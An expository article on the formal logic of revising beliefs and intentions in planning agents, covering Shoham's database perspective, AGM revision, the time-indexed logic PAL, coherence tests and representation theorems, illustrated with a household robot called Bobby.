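# Leon van der Torre and Marc van Zee on revising beliefs and intentions in planning agents

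## What a planning agent has to keep consistent

Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence study how an agent that plans ahead should change what it believes and what it has scheduled when it learns a new fact or takes on a new task. A standard theory of rational belief change has existed since 1985. Intentions are harder to fit in because they both depend on beliefs and produce them. An intention to go shopping, for example, depends on the belief that the shop will be open and produces the belief that there will be food in the house afterwards. Between 2014 and 2020 Marc van Zee, Leon van der Torre, Dragan Doder, Mehdi Dastani and several coauthors, working mainly from the University of Luxembourg, built a formal theory that covers both beliefs and intentions. It consists of a logic for statements about actions at numbered times, a test of whether plans fit beliefs, and rules for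 revising the two together.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), the article by van Zee, Doder and colleagues that sets out the whole theory, opens with a story that illustrates the problem through a household robot called Bobby. The first Bobby goes out to fetch beer, turns back when its owner's partner orders it to clean the house, and has the mop ready when a friend asks it to clear snow off a car. It has finished none of these tasks when the owner shouts for the beer again. After a software update, the second Bobby is slower to drop tasks. When its owner wants dinner at seven, it works out that the shop closes at five and leaves at the last possible moment, to keep its day free for other orders. An open bridge delays it, and it reaches the shop minutes after closing time. The third Bobby neither drops tasks nor puts them off. Its owner tells it to buy ingredients at 2 pm and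 cook at 6 pm. Around noon the partner tells it to clean the house thoroughly, which takes three hours, so it misses the 2 pm shopping trip.

Van Zee and colleagues compare the first robot to a stack, a list in which the newest item always comes first, and the second to a queue whose items the robot handles as late as it can. The third keeps a timetable but cannot move anything in it. Bobby is based on Willie, a robot in a 1990 article by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who wanted to know when an agent may give up a goal. The second and third Bobbies keep their goals well enough but get the timing wrong. An agent has to commit to a time as well as a goal because it uses its commitments as assumptions in further planning. For example, cooking at six makes sense only if the shopping at two goes ahead. The theory defines an intention as a pair (a, t), a commitment to do action a at time t.

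### Shoham's two databases

The emphasis on time comes from Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, who proposed the "database perspective" in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). In *Why Knowledge Representation Matters* (2016), he argues that someone who intends to read a book, but at no particular time, has committed to very little, and that it is hard to see how such an intention could ever lead to reading. He thinks the basic case should be an intention to read the book from two to four on Saturday, and that looser intentions, such as reading for a few hours at some point in the weekend, can be defined from it.

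Shoham treats the upkeep of plans as a database problem. A planner, such as a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, sends entries to two databases. One holds beliefs, each about a particular time, and the other holds intentions. Each database has to be consistent, both internally and with the other. The planner is a black box, so the theory doesn't cover how it makes decisions. For example, the theory doesn't address whether Bobby ought to clean the house at noon, only what else has to change once the planner has decided that he will.

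The conditions for consistency use two terms from planning. A precondition is what makes an action possible, and a postcondition is what is true right after the agent has done it. Shoham stated the conditions informally, and van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions* (2016), list them in roughly this form:

1. The beliefs do not contradict each other.
2. The agent intends at most one action for any given moment.
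3. If one intended action comes immediately after another, the postconditions of the earlier one do not contradict the preconditions of the later one.
4. If the agent intends an action, it does not believe that the preconditions are false.
5. If the agent intends an action, it believes that the postconditions will hold.

Conditions 4 and 5 deliberately treat preconditions and postconditions differently. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, someone who intends to take tomorrow's train to Paris must not believe that it is sold out, but need not believe that there are tickets left. They think requiring the second belief would amount to wishful thinking, because anyone who intended to present a paper at next year's conference would have to believe that the reviewers will accept it. But with no requirement at all, people could plan trips on trains they know to be full. The agent therefore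 assumes that preconditions hold until it learns otherwise. It must fully believe postconditions, because later plans build on them. For example, once the traveller has decided to take the train, they can arrange a seminar in Paris.

Shoham calls this an optimistic stance and thinks it matches how planners work. It is convenient, but a plan may then rest on many assumptions for which the agent has no evidence.

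Condition 3 has a gap too, since it covers only neighbouring moments. Suppose Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, and intends to buy food at nine and equipment at eleven. Condition 3 does not apply to the pair. Conditions 4 and 5 together expose the clash, but only if Bobby also believes that money spent at nine is still gone at eleven. The later papers replace these separate checks with a single test of whether the agent could carry out all its intended actions together.

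Shoham also sketched how revision should work. A belief that depends on an intention carries a label, so that the database can delete the belief if the intention is dropped. One deletion can force another. If Bobby intends to buy food and then cook it, but learns that it has no money, it drops the intention to buy food, then the belief that there will be food in the house, then the intention to cook. In Shoham's sketch, such changes pass back and forth between beliefs and intentions, possibly many times, and much of the later formal work consists of controlling this cascade.

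When a funder asked Shoham about possible applications of the idea, Shoham noticed that an ordinary calendar already stores intentions, though only rigid ones such as meetings. A project with the doctoral student Jacob Bank and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely led to a company, Timeful, which released its calendar application in July 2014. Google bought the company in 2015. The application stored meetings, phone calls, long reports and jogging three times a week in one format, with a description, times and conditions for carrying them out. Every task needed a scheduled day or a deadline. If a meeting later took a task's slot, the program moved the task, which the third Bobby could not do.

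The company's success, which Shoham traces directly to the 2009 paper, is weak evidence for a theory of revision. By his own account, the founders cared less about the specifics of their research than about how badly existing tools handled time, and the product also relied on machine learning and behavioural science. The idea it most clearly took from the paper is the rule that every intention has a time.

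### Intentions without goals

In his 1987 book on intention and plans, Michael Bratman attacked the view, common until then, that an intention is a combination of belief and desire. Intentions have their own norms. A person may desire two things while knowing that they cannot have both, but it would be irrational to intend both. People also tend not to reconsider their intentions, which Bratman thought useful because an agent with little time to think would waste it by reopening every plan whenever a new question came up.

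Shoham's databases keep Bratman's norm of consistency but relax his norm of means-end coherence, which requires an agent to add the steps it thinks a plan needs in time to carry them out. Under condition 4, Bobby may intend to cook tonight without a plan for getting ingredients, as long as its beliefs don't rule them out.

Cohen and Levesque turned this line of thought into a formal logic in 1990, defining intention in terms of goals. A persistent goal is one that the agent believes it has not yet reached, and that it will give up once it believes either that it has reached the goal or that it never will. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it, and of having believed just beforehand that one was about to do it. Van Zee and colleagues find this too complicated. They point out that nobody went on to establish the logic's basic mathematical properties. A textbook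 that Shoham co-wrote calls the approach "the road to hell". Most later logics of belief, desire and intention took intention as a starting point instead of defining it.

The Luxembourg theory does the same, and it leaves out goals. This makes the mathematics much easier, but the databases don't record what an intention was for. If Bobby cannot shop at two, the errand can be dropped from the databases, but finding another hour or shop is up to the planner.

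Cohen and Levesque also allowed that an agent might abandon a persistent goal for other reasons, but they did not analyse those reasons further. A theory of revision has to explain them, and such a theory already existed, at least for beliefs.

### Revising beliefs: the AGM theory

The theory is known by the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM lays down postulates, conditions that every acceptable revision procedure must meet, and leaves the procedure itself open. Van Zee and his coauthors work with a version from 1991 by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, who write everything the agent believes as one formula ψ and the new information as a formula φ. The revised beliefs are ψ ∘ φ. Six postulates take the place of AGM's original eight and are equivalent to them. In words:

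- R1: After the revision the agent believes the new information.
- R2: If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.
- R3: If the new information is not itself contradictory, the revised beliefs are not contradictory either.
- R4: Only content matters. Equivalent beliefs, revised by equivalent information, give equivalent results.
- R5: Suppose the agent revises by φ and then simply adds a second statement φ′. It ends up believing at least everything it would have believed after revising by "φ and φ′" in one step.
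- R6: If φ′ is compatible with the beliefs revised by φ, the converse holds as well, so both routes lead to the same beliefs.

R1 requires the agent to accept any new information it receives. The theory assumes that someone has already decided the information is worth believing, and this division of labour suits Shoham's planner and databases well.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that procedures of this kind all have the same shape. Call one complete way things could be a model. A total preorder ranks all models by plausibility: it allows ties, but it leaves no two models uncompared. A faithful assignment is a rule that gives each belief state ψ such a ranking, on three conditions. The models in which ψ is true all tie with each other. Each of them is strictly more plausible than any model in which ψ is false. And equivalent belief states get the same ranking. A revision procedure obeys R1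 to R6 exactly when some faithful assignment exists for which

Mod(ψ ∘ φ) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ).

Here Mod(φ) is the set of models in which φ is true, and ≤ψ is the ranking for ψ. To revise its beliefs with the new information φ, the agent keeps only the most plausible models in Mod(φ).

An example can use just two facts, whether the shop is open and whether Bobby has money. These give four models, and a model with a lower rank is more plausible.

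| Shop | Money | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| open | available | 0 |
| open | none | 1 |
| closed | available | 1 |
| closed | none | 2 |

Bobby starts out believing that the shop is open and that it has money, since both are true in the only model at rank 0. It then learns that the shop is closed. Two models fit this information, at ranks 1 and 2, and the revision keeps the one at rank 1. Bobby now believes that the shop is closed and still believes that it has money.

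Suppose Bobby had learned something vaguer, that the shop is closed or Bobby has no money, or both. Three models fit this news and two of them tie at rank 1, so Bobby would conclude that exactly one of the two is true, without knowing which. If Bobby then learned that the shop is closed, only the model with a closed shop and money would be left. Revising by both statements at once gives the same result, as R5 and R6 require.

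AGM requires a ranking, but whoever builds the agent chooses it. If the last model were moved up to rank 1, Bobby would also lose its belief about the money on learning that the shop is closed, and the procedure would still satisfy all six postulates. The formula produces new beliefs but no new ranking, which becomes a problem as soon as a second piece of news arrives.

This calculation does not include Bobby's intention to go shopping. Once Bobby believes that the shop is closed, condition 4 requires dropping that intention, but AGM has no rule for removing it.

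### Who wrote what

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham made the first attempt to supply such rules in *Joint Revision of Belief and Intention* (2010), which offers a formal model, postulates, and a representation theorem. The theorem, in the manner of Katsuno and Mendelzon, states that the procedures satisfying the postulates are exactly those given by a stated construction. The Luxembourg group started from this paper and kept finding faults in it. In the workshop paper *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (2015), van Zee, Dastani, Doder and van der Torre showed that the earlier paper's axioms are incomplete, meaning that some statements that hold in all its models cannot be proved. They also showed that its test of whether intentions fit beliefs is too weak, and they proposed new axioms and a new test.

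The same four authors published *AGM Revision of Beliefs about Action and Time* at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2015. That paper covers the revision of beliefs but not intentions. It represents beliefs in the group's own Parameterized-time Action Logic (PAL) and proves the Katsuno and Mendelzon result for beliefs up to a fixed moment.

Two 2016 papers by van Zee and Doder alone added the revision of intentions. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* appeared in April as a preliminary workshop version, and the conference paper, with nearly the same title, followed in September. In the conference paper, they report a more serious fault in the 2010 work. The 2010 theorem depends on a circular definition, so it does not cover beliefs about what is possible or necessary.

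Van Zee's doctoral thesis, *Rational Architecture* (2017), which van der Torre supervised, followed a year later. It applies the logic to enterprise architects, who plan the computer systems of large organisations over many years and cannot check every assumption in advance. The 2020 article by van Zee, Doder, van der Torre, Dastani, Icard and Pacuit combines this work, with full proofs and an account of repeated revision. Icard and Pacuit were also two of the three people who wrote the 2010 paper that this article replaces.

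## Writing down beliefs and plans, and testing whether they fit together

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved their theorem for propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". This logic can express "the shop is open", but a planning agent also has beliefs about what it could do at two o'clock and what that would make possible at six. In *AGM Revision of Beliefs about Action and Time*, Van Zee, Doder and colleagues designed PAL to express such beliefs. They kept it as close to propositional logic as they could so that the theorem would still apply. The 2020 article uses a slightly richer version that also has preconditions for whole sequences of actions.

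### Dated statements and branching futures

PAL has four kinds of basic expression, and time runs in whole numbers from 0.

- pₜ means that the fact p is true at time t.
- do(a)ₜ means that the agent does action a at time t, which takes it from t to t+1.
- pre(a)ₜ and post(a)ₜ mean that the precondition or the postcondition of a is true at time t. Preconditions can also cover a sequence: pre(food, cook)₀ means that at time 0 everything is in place for buying food and then cooking at time 1.
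- □ₜφ means that φ is necessary as of time t, and ◇ₜφ that it is still possible as of time t.

A precondition is a named fact. Van Zee and colleagues note that they could have written "hasEnoughMoneyForFood" instead of pre(food). PAL does not derive the fact that groceries cost money, so someone has to enter which actions, and which sequences of actions, the agent can afford.

In their running example, Bobby again cannot afford both groceries and cleaning equipment, and its possible futures up to time 2 form a small tree with three paths:

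| Path | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cooking path | buy food | cook |
| lazy path | buy food | do nothing |
| cleaning path | do nothing | buy equipment |

Each point in the tree is labelled with the facts that are true there, and each branch is labelled with an action. Branches leaving the same point always have different actions, so the tree forks only where the agent has a choice. If Bobby doesn't know whether a bridge will be open, PAL represents this uncertainty as several trees compatible with Bobby's beliefs, some with an open bridge and some without, rather than as a fork within one tree.

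A model is a tree with one path marked as actual, and statements are true or false on a path. ◇ₜφ is true on a path exactly when φ is true on at least one path that matches it up to time t, both in facts and in actions already taken. For example, ◇₀do(cook)₁ is true on all three of Bobby's paths because cooking is still open at time 0, but ◇₁do(cook)₁ is false on the cleaning path because by time 1 Bobby has no food and can no longer switch to a path where it has food.

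### The axioms and the completeness theorem

Most of PAL's axioms are standard for logics of necessity, or ensure that the past is settled and that options only shrink as time passes. These are the ones specific to action:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| do(a)ₜ for some a, and do(a)ₜ → ¬do(b)ₜ for every other b | The agent does exactly one action at each moment. Doing nothing counts as an action. |
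| do(a)ₜ → post(a)ₜ₊₁ | Postconditions always follow. |
| pre(a)ₜ → ◇ₜdo(a)ₜ | If the precondition is true, the agent can do the action. |
| (pre(a, b)ₜ ∧ do(a)ₜ) → pre(b)ₜ₊₁ | After the first step of a feasible sequence, the rest is still feasible. |
| (do(a)ₜ ∧ φ) → □ₜ(do(a)ₜ → φ), for any φ settled by time t+1 | Actions are deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same result. |

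The last axiom is false without its restriction on φ. *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues, 2015) omits the restriction. Bobby can buy food and then cook, so the unrestricted axiom would imply that Bobby necessarily cooks whenever it buys food, which the lazy path contradicts. The IJCAI paper of the same year includes the restriction.

Determinism also prevents PAL from representing an action that sometimes fails, such as catching a train that may break down, as a single action with two outcomes.

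The completeness theorem states that one can derive φ from a set of assumptions Σ (Σ ⊢ φ) exactly when φ is true in every model of Σ (Σ ⊨ φ). The theory needs this because the databases contain formulas, while the plausibility rankings of AGM revision rank models. Without the theorem, a test on formulas could give a different answer from the same test on trees.

The authors prove the harder direction by showing that every consistent set of statements has a model. They enlarge the set until it contains every statement or its negation. They then build a tree whose points at time t are groups of enlarged sets that agree on everything up to t. In the 2020 article, van Zee and colleagues add that a program can always determine whether a PAL formula has a model, because every formula mentions a latest time and there are only finitely many different trees to check up to that time.

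### Why possibility needs a date

In their 2010 logic, Icard, Pacuit and Shoham put dates on facts and actions but not on possibility. They wrote ◇ without a subscript and evaluated it at the moment under consideration. Their axiom linking preconditions to actions was pre(a)ₜ → ◇do(a)ₜ.

Van Zee and colleagues refute this axiom with a counterexample that has two paths. The precondition of action a is true at time 1 on both paths, but the agent then does a on one and b on the other. At time 2 on the path with b, it is still true that the precondition of a held at time 1, but it is no longer possible that the agent did a, because the path with a has already split off. For example, Bobby may correctly believe in the evening that it had the money for groceries that morning, but if it did something else instead, it is no longer possible that it bought them then.

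The second defect, which better axioms cannot repair, is that the 2010 logic is not compact. A logic is compact if a set of statements has a model whenever every finite subset of it has one. A counterexample is the set containing, for each time, the statements that p is true then and that p could be false then. Every finite subset has a model, because we can choose a standpoint earlier than all the times it mentions, when a path on which p later fails is still open. The whole set has no model. Time in the 2010 logic has no beginning, so there are moments before any standpoint, and p cannot be false at those moments because its truth there is already settled.

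The 2010 logic is not compact, meaning that some conclusions follow from an infinite set of assumptions but not from any finite part of it. A formal proof can use only finitely many assumptions, so no list of axioms can prove everything that follows in this logic. Van Zee and colleagues therefore changed the language so that each statement of possibility includes a date.

### Can an agent act without the precondition?

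In PAL, a true precondition is enough to make an action possible, but the axiom leaves open whether the agent could act without it. The IJCAI paper illustrates the effect on revision with a calendar program. The program believes that its user will attend the IJCAI conference in July, because the user has submitted a paper. In March it learns that the conference has rejected the paper, so the precondition for attending will be false in July.

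The two beliefs are consistent under PAL's axiom, so postulate R2 requires the program to keep both. It then believes that the user will attend and that the precondition for attending will be false.

Van Zee and colleagues concede that this may be too weak for some purposes, and offer a stronger axiom:

pre(a)ₜ ↔ ◇ₜdo(a)ₜ

Now a false precondition makes the action impossible. The news contradicts the belief about July, and R1 requires the program to accept the news, so the program must give up that belief. The completeness theorem still holds after the change.

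However, under the stronger axiom, an agent that assumes it will carry out its intentions must believe all their preconditions. If the agent does action a at time t, then doing a at time t is possible, and the axiom implies that a's precondition is true. Shoham's conditions were meant to avoid this wishful thinking, so the 2020 article keeps the weaker axiom and uses a separate coherence test to catch the case of the rejected paper.

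### Strong and weak beliefs

Such a test has to compare intentions with beliefs that do not already depend on them. Drew McDermott, an artificial intelligence researcher, showed why in 1982 with a story about Nell, who is tied to a railway track while a train approaches. Dudley, a problem solver, believes that Nell is about to be run over and makes a plan to rescue her. Because he expects the plan to work, he now believes that she will be safe. The plan then has no justification, so he deletes it. Without the plan, he again believes that Nell is in danger, and he goes back to planning.

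The way out of the loop is to keep two sets of beliefs, which the Luxembourg group, following Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, call strong and weak. A strong belief is about what is possible or necessary as of time 0, whatever the agent decides to do. Formally, strong beliefs are built from statements of the form □₀ψ with "and" and "not", and the belief database contains these and everything that follows from them. Weak beliefs come from adding the intentions. If SB is the belief database and I the intention database,

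WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I}),

where Cn stands for everything that follows. Dudley's strong belief is that Nell will be run over unless he acts. His plan does not change that. That Nell will be safe is only a weak belief, and as long as he justifies his plans by strong beliefs alone, he has no reason to drop the rescue.

A strong belief is true of the whole tree, whichever path is the actual one. Adding intentions narrows the tree to some of its paths. If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, only the cooking path is left. Bobby then weakly believes that there will be food at time 1, that dinner will be ready at time 2, and that it won't buy equipment at time 1.

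The 2010 paper also separated beliefs that depend on intentions from beliefs that don't, but it allowed the second kind to include plain predictions. Van Zee and Doder describe an agent in Luxembourg with a travel budget for only one of two conferences, IJCAI in New York in July and ECAI in The Hague in August. The agent believes that it will go to ECAI, because the trip is cheap, and that it cannot attend both, but it intends to go to IJCAI. The 2010 test accepts this because going to IJCAI is possible in itself, yet adding the intention to the beliefs produces a contradiction. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* reduces the problem to an agent who believes that p is true at time 1 and that p at time 1 is incompatible with action a at time 2. If the agent also has the intention (a, 2), it passes the 2010 test even though its beliefs and intention contradict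 each other. PAL's belief database may contain "I can go to ECAI" but not the prediction "I will go to ECAI".

### Four tests of coherence

The group considered four tests of whether intentions fit beliefs.

The workshop paper starts with the most literal reading of Shoham's condition on postconditions, which requires the belief database to entail the postconditions of all intended actions. This adds "Nell will be safe" to the beliefs from which Dudley plans, and so brings back the loop.

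**One possible path with every precondition.** Icard, Pacuit and Shoham required

◇ ⋀ pre(a)ₜ, for all (a, t) in I.

The test requires a possible path on which the preconditions of every intended action are true at the time planned for that action. The agent need not carry out the actions on that path. In the workshop paper's example, a robot intends to fetch the newspaper, bring it to its owner and then make breakfast. The robot passes the test because there is a possible path on which all three preconditions are true, even though it does none of the three things on that path.

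Suppose the agent with the conference budget intends to attend both conferences. On one such path, it stays at home in July and goes to ECAI in August. The precondition for IJCAI is true in July because the agent has the money, and the precondition for ECAI is true in August because the agent skipped IJCAI and still has the money. The test accepts both intentions because of a path on which the agent carries out only one of them.

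**Consistency with postconditions and preconditions.** In the workshop paper, van Zee and colleagues replaced this with a test that adds the postconditions and preconditions of all intended actions to the beliefs and requires the result to be consistent. This test correctly rejects the robot's plan for the newspaper. In the 2020 article they judge it too weak as well, because meeting the precondition of each action does not guarantee meeting the precondition for doing them all.

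This test can also fail in the budget example, because it adds the results of the intended actions but not the actions themselves. Suppose the agent's only relevant belief is that it cannot attend both conferences, and the postcondition of attending IJCAI is that the agent is in New York. That postcondition can be true even if the agent doesn't attend, for instance if a friend pays for a holiday there. The agent could then have the money in July, be in New York without having attended IJCAI, and still have the money for ECAI in August. This is consistent with the agent's belief and makes all the preconditions and postconditions true, so the test accepts two intentions that the agent believes it cannot carry out together.

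**The precondition of the whole sequence.** Van Zee and Doder added preconditions for sequences to PAL in order to close such gaps. Their test, which the 2020 article keeps, takes the stretch of time from the first intended action to the last. At each moment with an intention, the sequence must contain the intended action. At each free moment it may contain any action at all. Cohere(I) is the statement that, as of time 0, it is possible that the precondition of at least one such sequence is true. The databases are coherent if the strong beliefs do not rule this out:

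SB ⊬ ¬Cohere(I).

If there are only two actions, a and b, and the agent intends a at time 1 and b at time 3, then time 2 is free and

Cohere(I) = ◇₀(pre(a, a, b)₁ ∨ pre(a, b, b)₁).

For the two conferences, the test requires ◇₀pre(IJCAI, ECAI)₀. The agent's beliefs rule this out, though they allow each conference separately. The test also covers the rejected paper, since an agent that strongly believes the precondition for attending will be false cannot coherently intend to attend. But an agent still waiting for the reviewers does not have to believe they will accept the paper.

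Shoham's condition on neighbouring actions also follows. If pre(a, b)ₜ is true and the agent does a, the axioms imply that the postcondition of a and the precondition of b both hold at time t+1, so the two cannot conflict. The test also covers actions that are not neighbours. If Bobby plans to buy food at nine and equipment at eleven, the test checks whether some action at ten would make the whole sequence feasible.

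In Bobby's tree, buying food at time 0 and cooking at time 1 is a coherent plan because pre(food, cook)₀ is true at the root. Buying food at time 0 and equipment at time 1 is incoherent because pre(food, equip)₀ is false there.

Coherence guarantees that the weak beliefs are consistent. From the precondition of a sequence one can derive, step by step, that there is a possible path on which the agent does every action in it. The converse does not hold, and van Zee and colleagues use the plan to buy both food and equipment to show this. As they set it up, the example fails. They list among Bobby's strong beliefs that it cannot buy both, and this contradicts the assumption that it will, so the weak beliefs are inconsistent after all. (Van Zee and Doder reached that verdict in 2016 for the two conferences.)

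The example works if Bobby has the weaker belief that the precondition for buying both is certainly false. In PAL an agent may act even when the precondition doesn't hold, so assuming that Bobby buys both leads to no contradiction. The weak beliefs are then consistent, but the plan is still incoherent. The final test therefore requires more than consistency, though a plan can pass even if the agent thinks it very unlikely to work. The 2020 article suggests requiring a minimum probability as a possible extension.

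### What the final test costs

The formula Cohere(I) gets long because it allows any action at a free moment. With n actions and k free moments between the first and last intentions, it has nᵏ alternatives. Bobby can buy food, buy equipment, cook or do nothing, so one free hour gives 4 alternatives and five give 1,024. For a robot with twenty actions, five free hours would give 3.2 million.

Van Zee and Doder acknowledge this drawback in a footnote. They suggest giving each action in a precondition its own time, such as pre(a, b) at times (1, 3), so that free moments need no entry. They expect this to be straightforward but keep the long form because it is closer to the original language. The shorter notation would still need new axioms, since the current ones link a sequence to its parts one moment at a time.

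Another option is to require a possible path on which the agent does every intended action and each action's precondition is true when it is time for that action. The length of this formula grows only with the number of intentions, and every coherent pair of databases satisfies it. It also rejects the two conferences. But it is weaker than the final test, because in PAL pre(food, equip) is a separate fact that does not follow from its parts. The formula would therefore accept Bobby's shopping plan even if his only relevant belief were that the joint precondition is false.

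## Revising beliefs and intentions once

The coherence test shows whether plans fit beliefs, but not what to change when they stop fitting. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cook, and its planner sends the databases a new fact, a new task, or both. In the procedure of van Zee and colleagues, the input is a pair (φ, i), where φ is a strong belief and i an intention. If there is no new fact, φ is ⊤, a statement that is always true. If there is no new task, i is ε, the empty intention. The procedure has three steps:

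1. Fix a time bound t that is at least as late as every time mentioned in the beliefs, the intentions and the input.
2. Revise the strong beliefs by φ, following R1 to R6.
3. Revise the intentions by i, following five more postulates, P1 to P5, so that they are coherent with the beliefs from step 2.

With ∘ₜ for step 2 and ⊗ₜ for step 3, the whole revision is

(ψ, I) ∗ₜ (φ, i) = (ψ ∘ₜ φ, I) ⊗ₜ i.

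Step 2 does not take the intentions into account. Step 3 changes the weak beliefs, because they depend on the intentions, but not the strong beliefs. Bobby can give up a plan because it has learned that there is no money, but it cannot conclude that there is money because it has a plan that needs some. That would be wishful thinking, which van Zee and colleagues describe as treating the desire or intention for something to be true as evidence that it is true.

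This order also stops the cascade in Shoham's sketch. The agent tests its intentions only against strong beliefs, which step 3 cannot change, so one pass is enough.

### Five postulates for intentions

Step 3 turns the intention database I into a new one, I′. In the table, ψ stands for the beliefs after step 2.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (ψ, I′) is coherent. | The agent ends up with intentions that fit its beliefs. |
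| P2 | If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′. | If the new intention fits the beliefs on its own, the agent adopts it, even if all the old ones have to go. |
| P3 | If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′. | If everything fits together, the agent adds the new intention and drops nothing. |
| P4 | I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i} | The agent adopts no other intentions. |
| P5 | If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent. | The agent drops nothing that it could have kept alongside the rest. |

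P3 is redundant because it follows from P4 and P5. Suppose that I ∪ {i} is coherent. By P4, I′ contains nothing outside that set, and if I′ left anything out, I ∪ {i} would be a larger coherent set, which P5 forbids. According to van Zee and Doder, the 2010 paper by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham already had P1 to P4, but not P5. P3 was not redundant there, because it stopped an agent from dropping old intentions when there was no conflict, although the agent could still drop all of them over the slightest conflict.

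Together, the remaining four postulates require the agent to keep a coherent set of old and new intentions that cannot be enlarged, and to include the new one if it is feasible. They make sense only for consistent information, because if φ is a contradiction, R1 makes the beliefs contradictory too, and then no set of intentions can satisfy P1.

P2 gives new tasks a high priority. If Bobby has ten small errands planned and a new purchase would use up the whole budget, accepting the purchase means dropping all ten errands. Van Zee and colleagues follow AGM in assuming that someone has already checked whether the input deserves acceptance, and they note that a more conservative theory could omit P2. Even so, the agent rejects a new intention that conflicts with its beliefs, whereas it must accept new information φ whatever it believed before.

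P5 can preserve intentions that no longer serve a purpose. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cook, but learns that the stove will be broken. It drops the intention to cook. If it still considers shopping possible, P5 requires it to keep the intention to shop, even if cooking was the only reason to go. The planner cannot withdraw that intention directly, because the input (φ, i) can only add an intention. But it can schedule "do nothing" for the same hour, which removes the intention to shop.

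### Bobby changes its mind

Take Bobby's tree from the previous section, with its cooking, lazy and cleaning paths. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. The planner now asks it to buy cleaning equipment at time 1, with no new information:

(ψ, {(food, 0), (cook, 1)}) ∗₁ (⊤, (equip, 1)).

Buying equipment is possible on the cleaning path, so P2 requires Bobby to adopt the new intention. He must drop cooking because he can intend only one action for time 1. Shopping at time 0 doesn't conflict with the timing of his other intentions, but he must drop it too because he believes that the precondition for buying food and then equipment is false. The result is I′ = {(equip, 1)}.

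Bobby's strong beliefs have not changed, and it still believes that it could buy food and cook. In its weak beliefs, it no longer expects to have food at time 1 and now expects to have equipment at time 2.

### Facts and tasks that arrive together

Sending φ and i together can give a different result from sending φ alone and then i alone, even though the procedure revises beliefs before intentions. Van Zee and colleagues show this with an example. A person can go to the dentist or stay at work at time 0, and then eat out or see a film at time 1. They intend to go to the dentist and then eat out. They learn that they cannot eat after the dentist, and also decide to see a film at time 1.

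If both inputs arrive together, P2 requires the person to add the film to their schedule, and they drop eating out because it is planned for the same time. The dentist appointment is compatible with the film, so P5 requires them to keep it. They end up with two intentions, the dentist and the film.

If the news about eating arrives first, the person has to give up either the dentist or the meal, and the postulates allow both choices. Suppose they keep the meal. When the film arrives, it replaces the meal and is the only intention left. The dentist appointment would fit again, but the database has no record of it.

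Van Zee and colleagues conclude that a postulate requiring revision at once and revision in sequence to give the same result would conflict with P5. Their example shows this only for someone who keeps the meal. For someone who keeps the dentist, the results match when the new task is the film but differ when it is staying at work at time 0. Revising by both the fact and the task at once then leaves work and the meal, while revising in sequence leaves only work. Whichever intention the person keeps at first, some new task makes the results differ, so the conclusion is correct for every procedure that obeys P1 to P5. A planner that already has a fact and a task to report should send them together.

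### Why revision needs a time bound

Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem requires a single formula ψ that represents all the agent's beliefs. In PAL there is generally no such formula, because time has no end. If Bobby believes that the shop will be open at time 0, at time 1, at time 2 and so on, a formula listing all these beliefs would be infinitely long.

With a time bound t, revision covers only formulas about times up to t. A precondition for a sequence of actions is included only if the last action starts by time t. With a bound of 3, for example, pre(a)₃ is included but pre(a, b, c)₃ is not, because action c would start at time 5. This rule limits the length of these sequences, so there are only finitely many basic facts.

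Cutting all trees off at t then leaves finitely many different trees, because there are finitely many actions and combinations of facts at each moment. Van Zee and colleagues describe every conceivable path up to t by listing which facts are true or false at each moment and which actions the agent does. They then construct a formula for each tree, which states that each path in the tree is possible and that every other path is impossible. Joining the formulas for several trees with "or" gives a formula for any set of strong beliefs up to t.

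This formula is useful in proofs but too large for a program to work with directly. With four actions, ten facts and a bound of 1, there are up to (4 × 2¹⁰)², or about 16.8 million, descriptions of a path. The formula for a single tree has to specify, for each description, whether the tree contains a path that matches it.

The bound also creates a theoretical problem. Each value of t has its own revision procedure, and no postulate relates one procedure to another. If the planner adds a task for the following week, the agent needs a later bound, and the theory allows the new procedure to give a different result for the same news about tomorrow.

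Faiq Falakh, Sebastian Rudolph and Kai Sauerwald have since extended Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem to every logic with a classical notion of truth in a model, including PAL without a time bound. Their ranking compares any two models but is not always transitive, so A can be at least as plausible as B, and B as C, without A being at least as plausible as C. They also require that consistent information always has most plausible models and that the agent's language can describe them. Belief revision can therefore have a representation theorem without the time bound, but the bound allows a simpler theorem with a transitive ranking.

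### The representation theorems

Van Zee and colleagues proved the theorem for beliefs alone in their IJCAI paper of 2015. A revision procedure bounded by t obeys R1 to R6 exactly when there is a faithful assignment for which

Mod(ψ ∘ₜ φ) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ᵗψ).

The faithful assignment must meet Katsuno and Mendelzon's three conditions and a fourth, which requires two models to rank equally if their trees and their actual paths are the same up to t. Without this condition, the ranking could depend on events after t that no formula in the restricted language can describe.

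Adding intentions requires a stricter fourth condition. Suppose two models have the same tree, but Bobby cooks on the actual path of one and does nothing on the actual path of the other. If the second model were more plausible, learning something about the shop might lead Bobby to believe that it will do nothing, which is a prediction about its own choice rather than a strong belief. The 2020 article therefore treats models as equally plausible whenever their trees are the same up to t, even if their actual paths differ.

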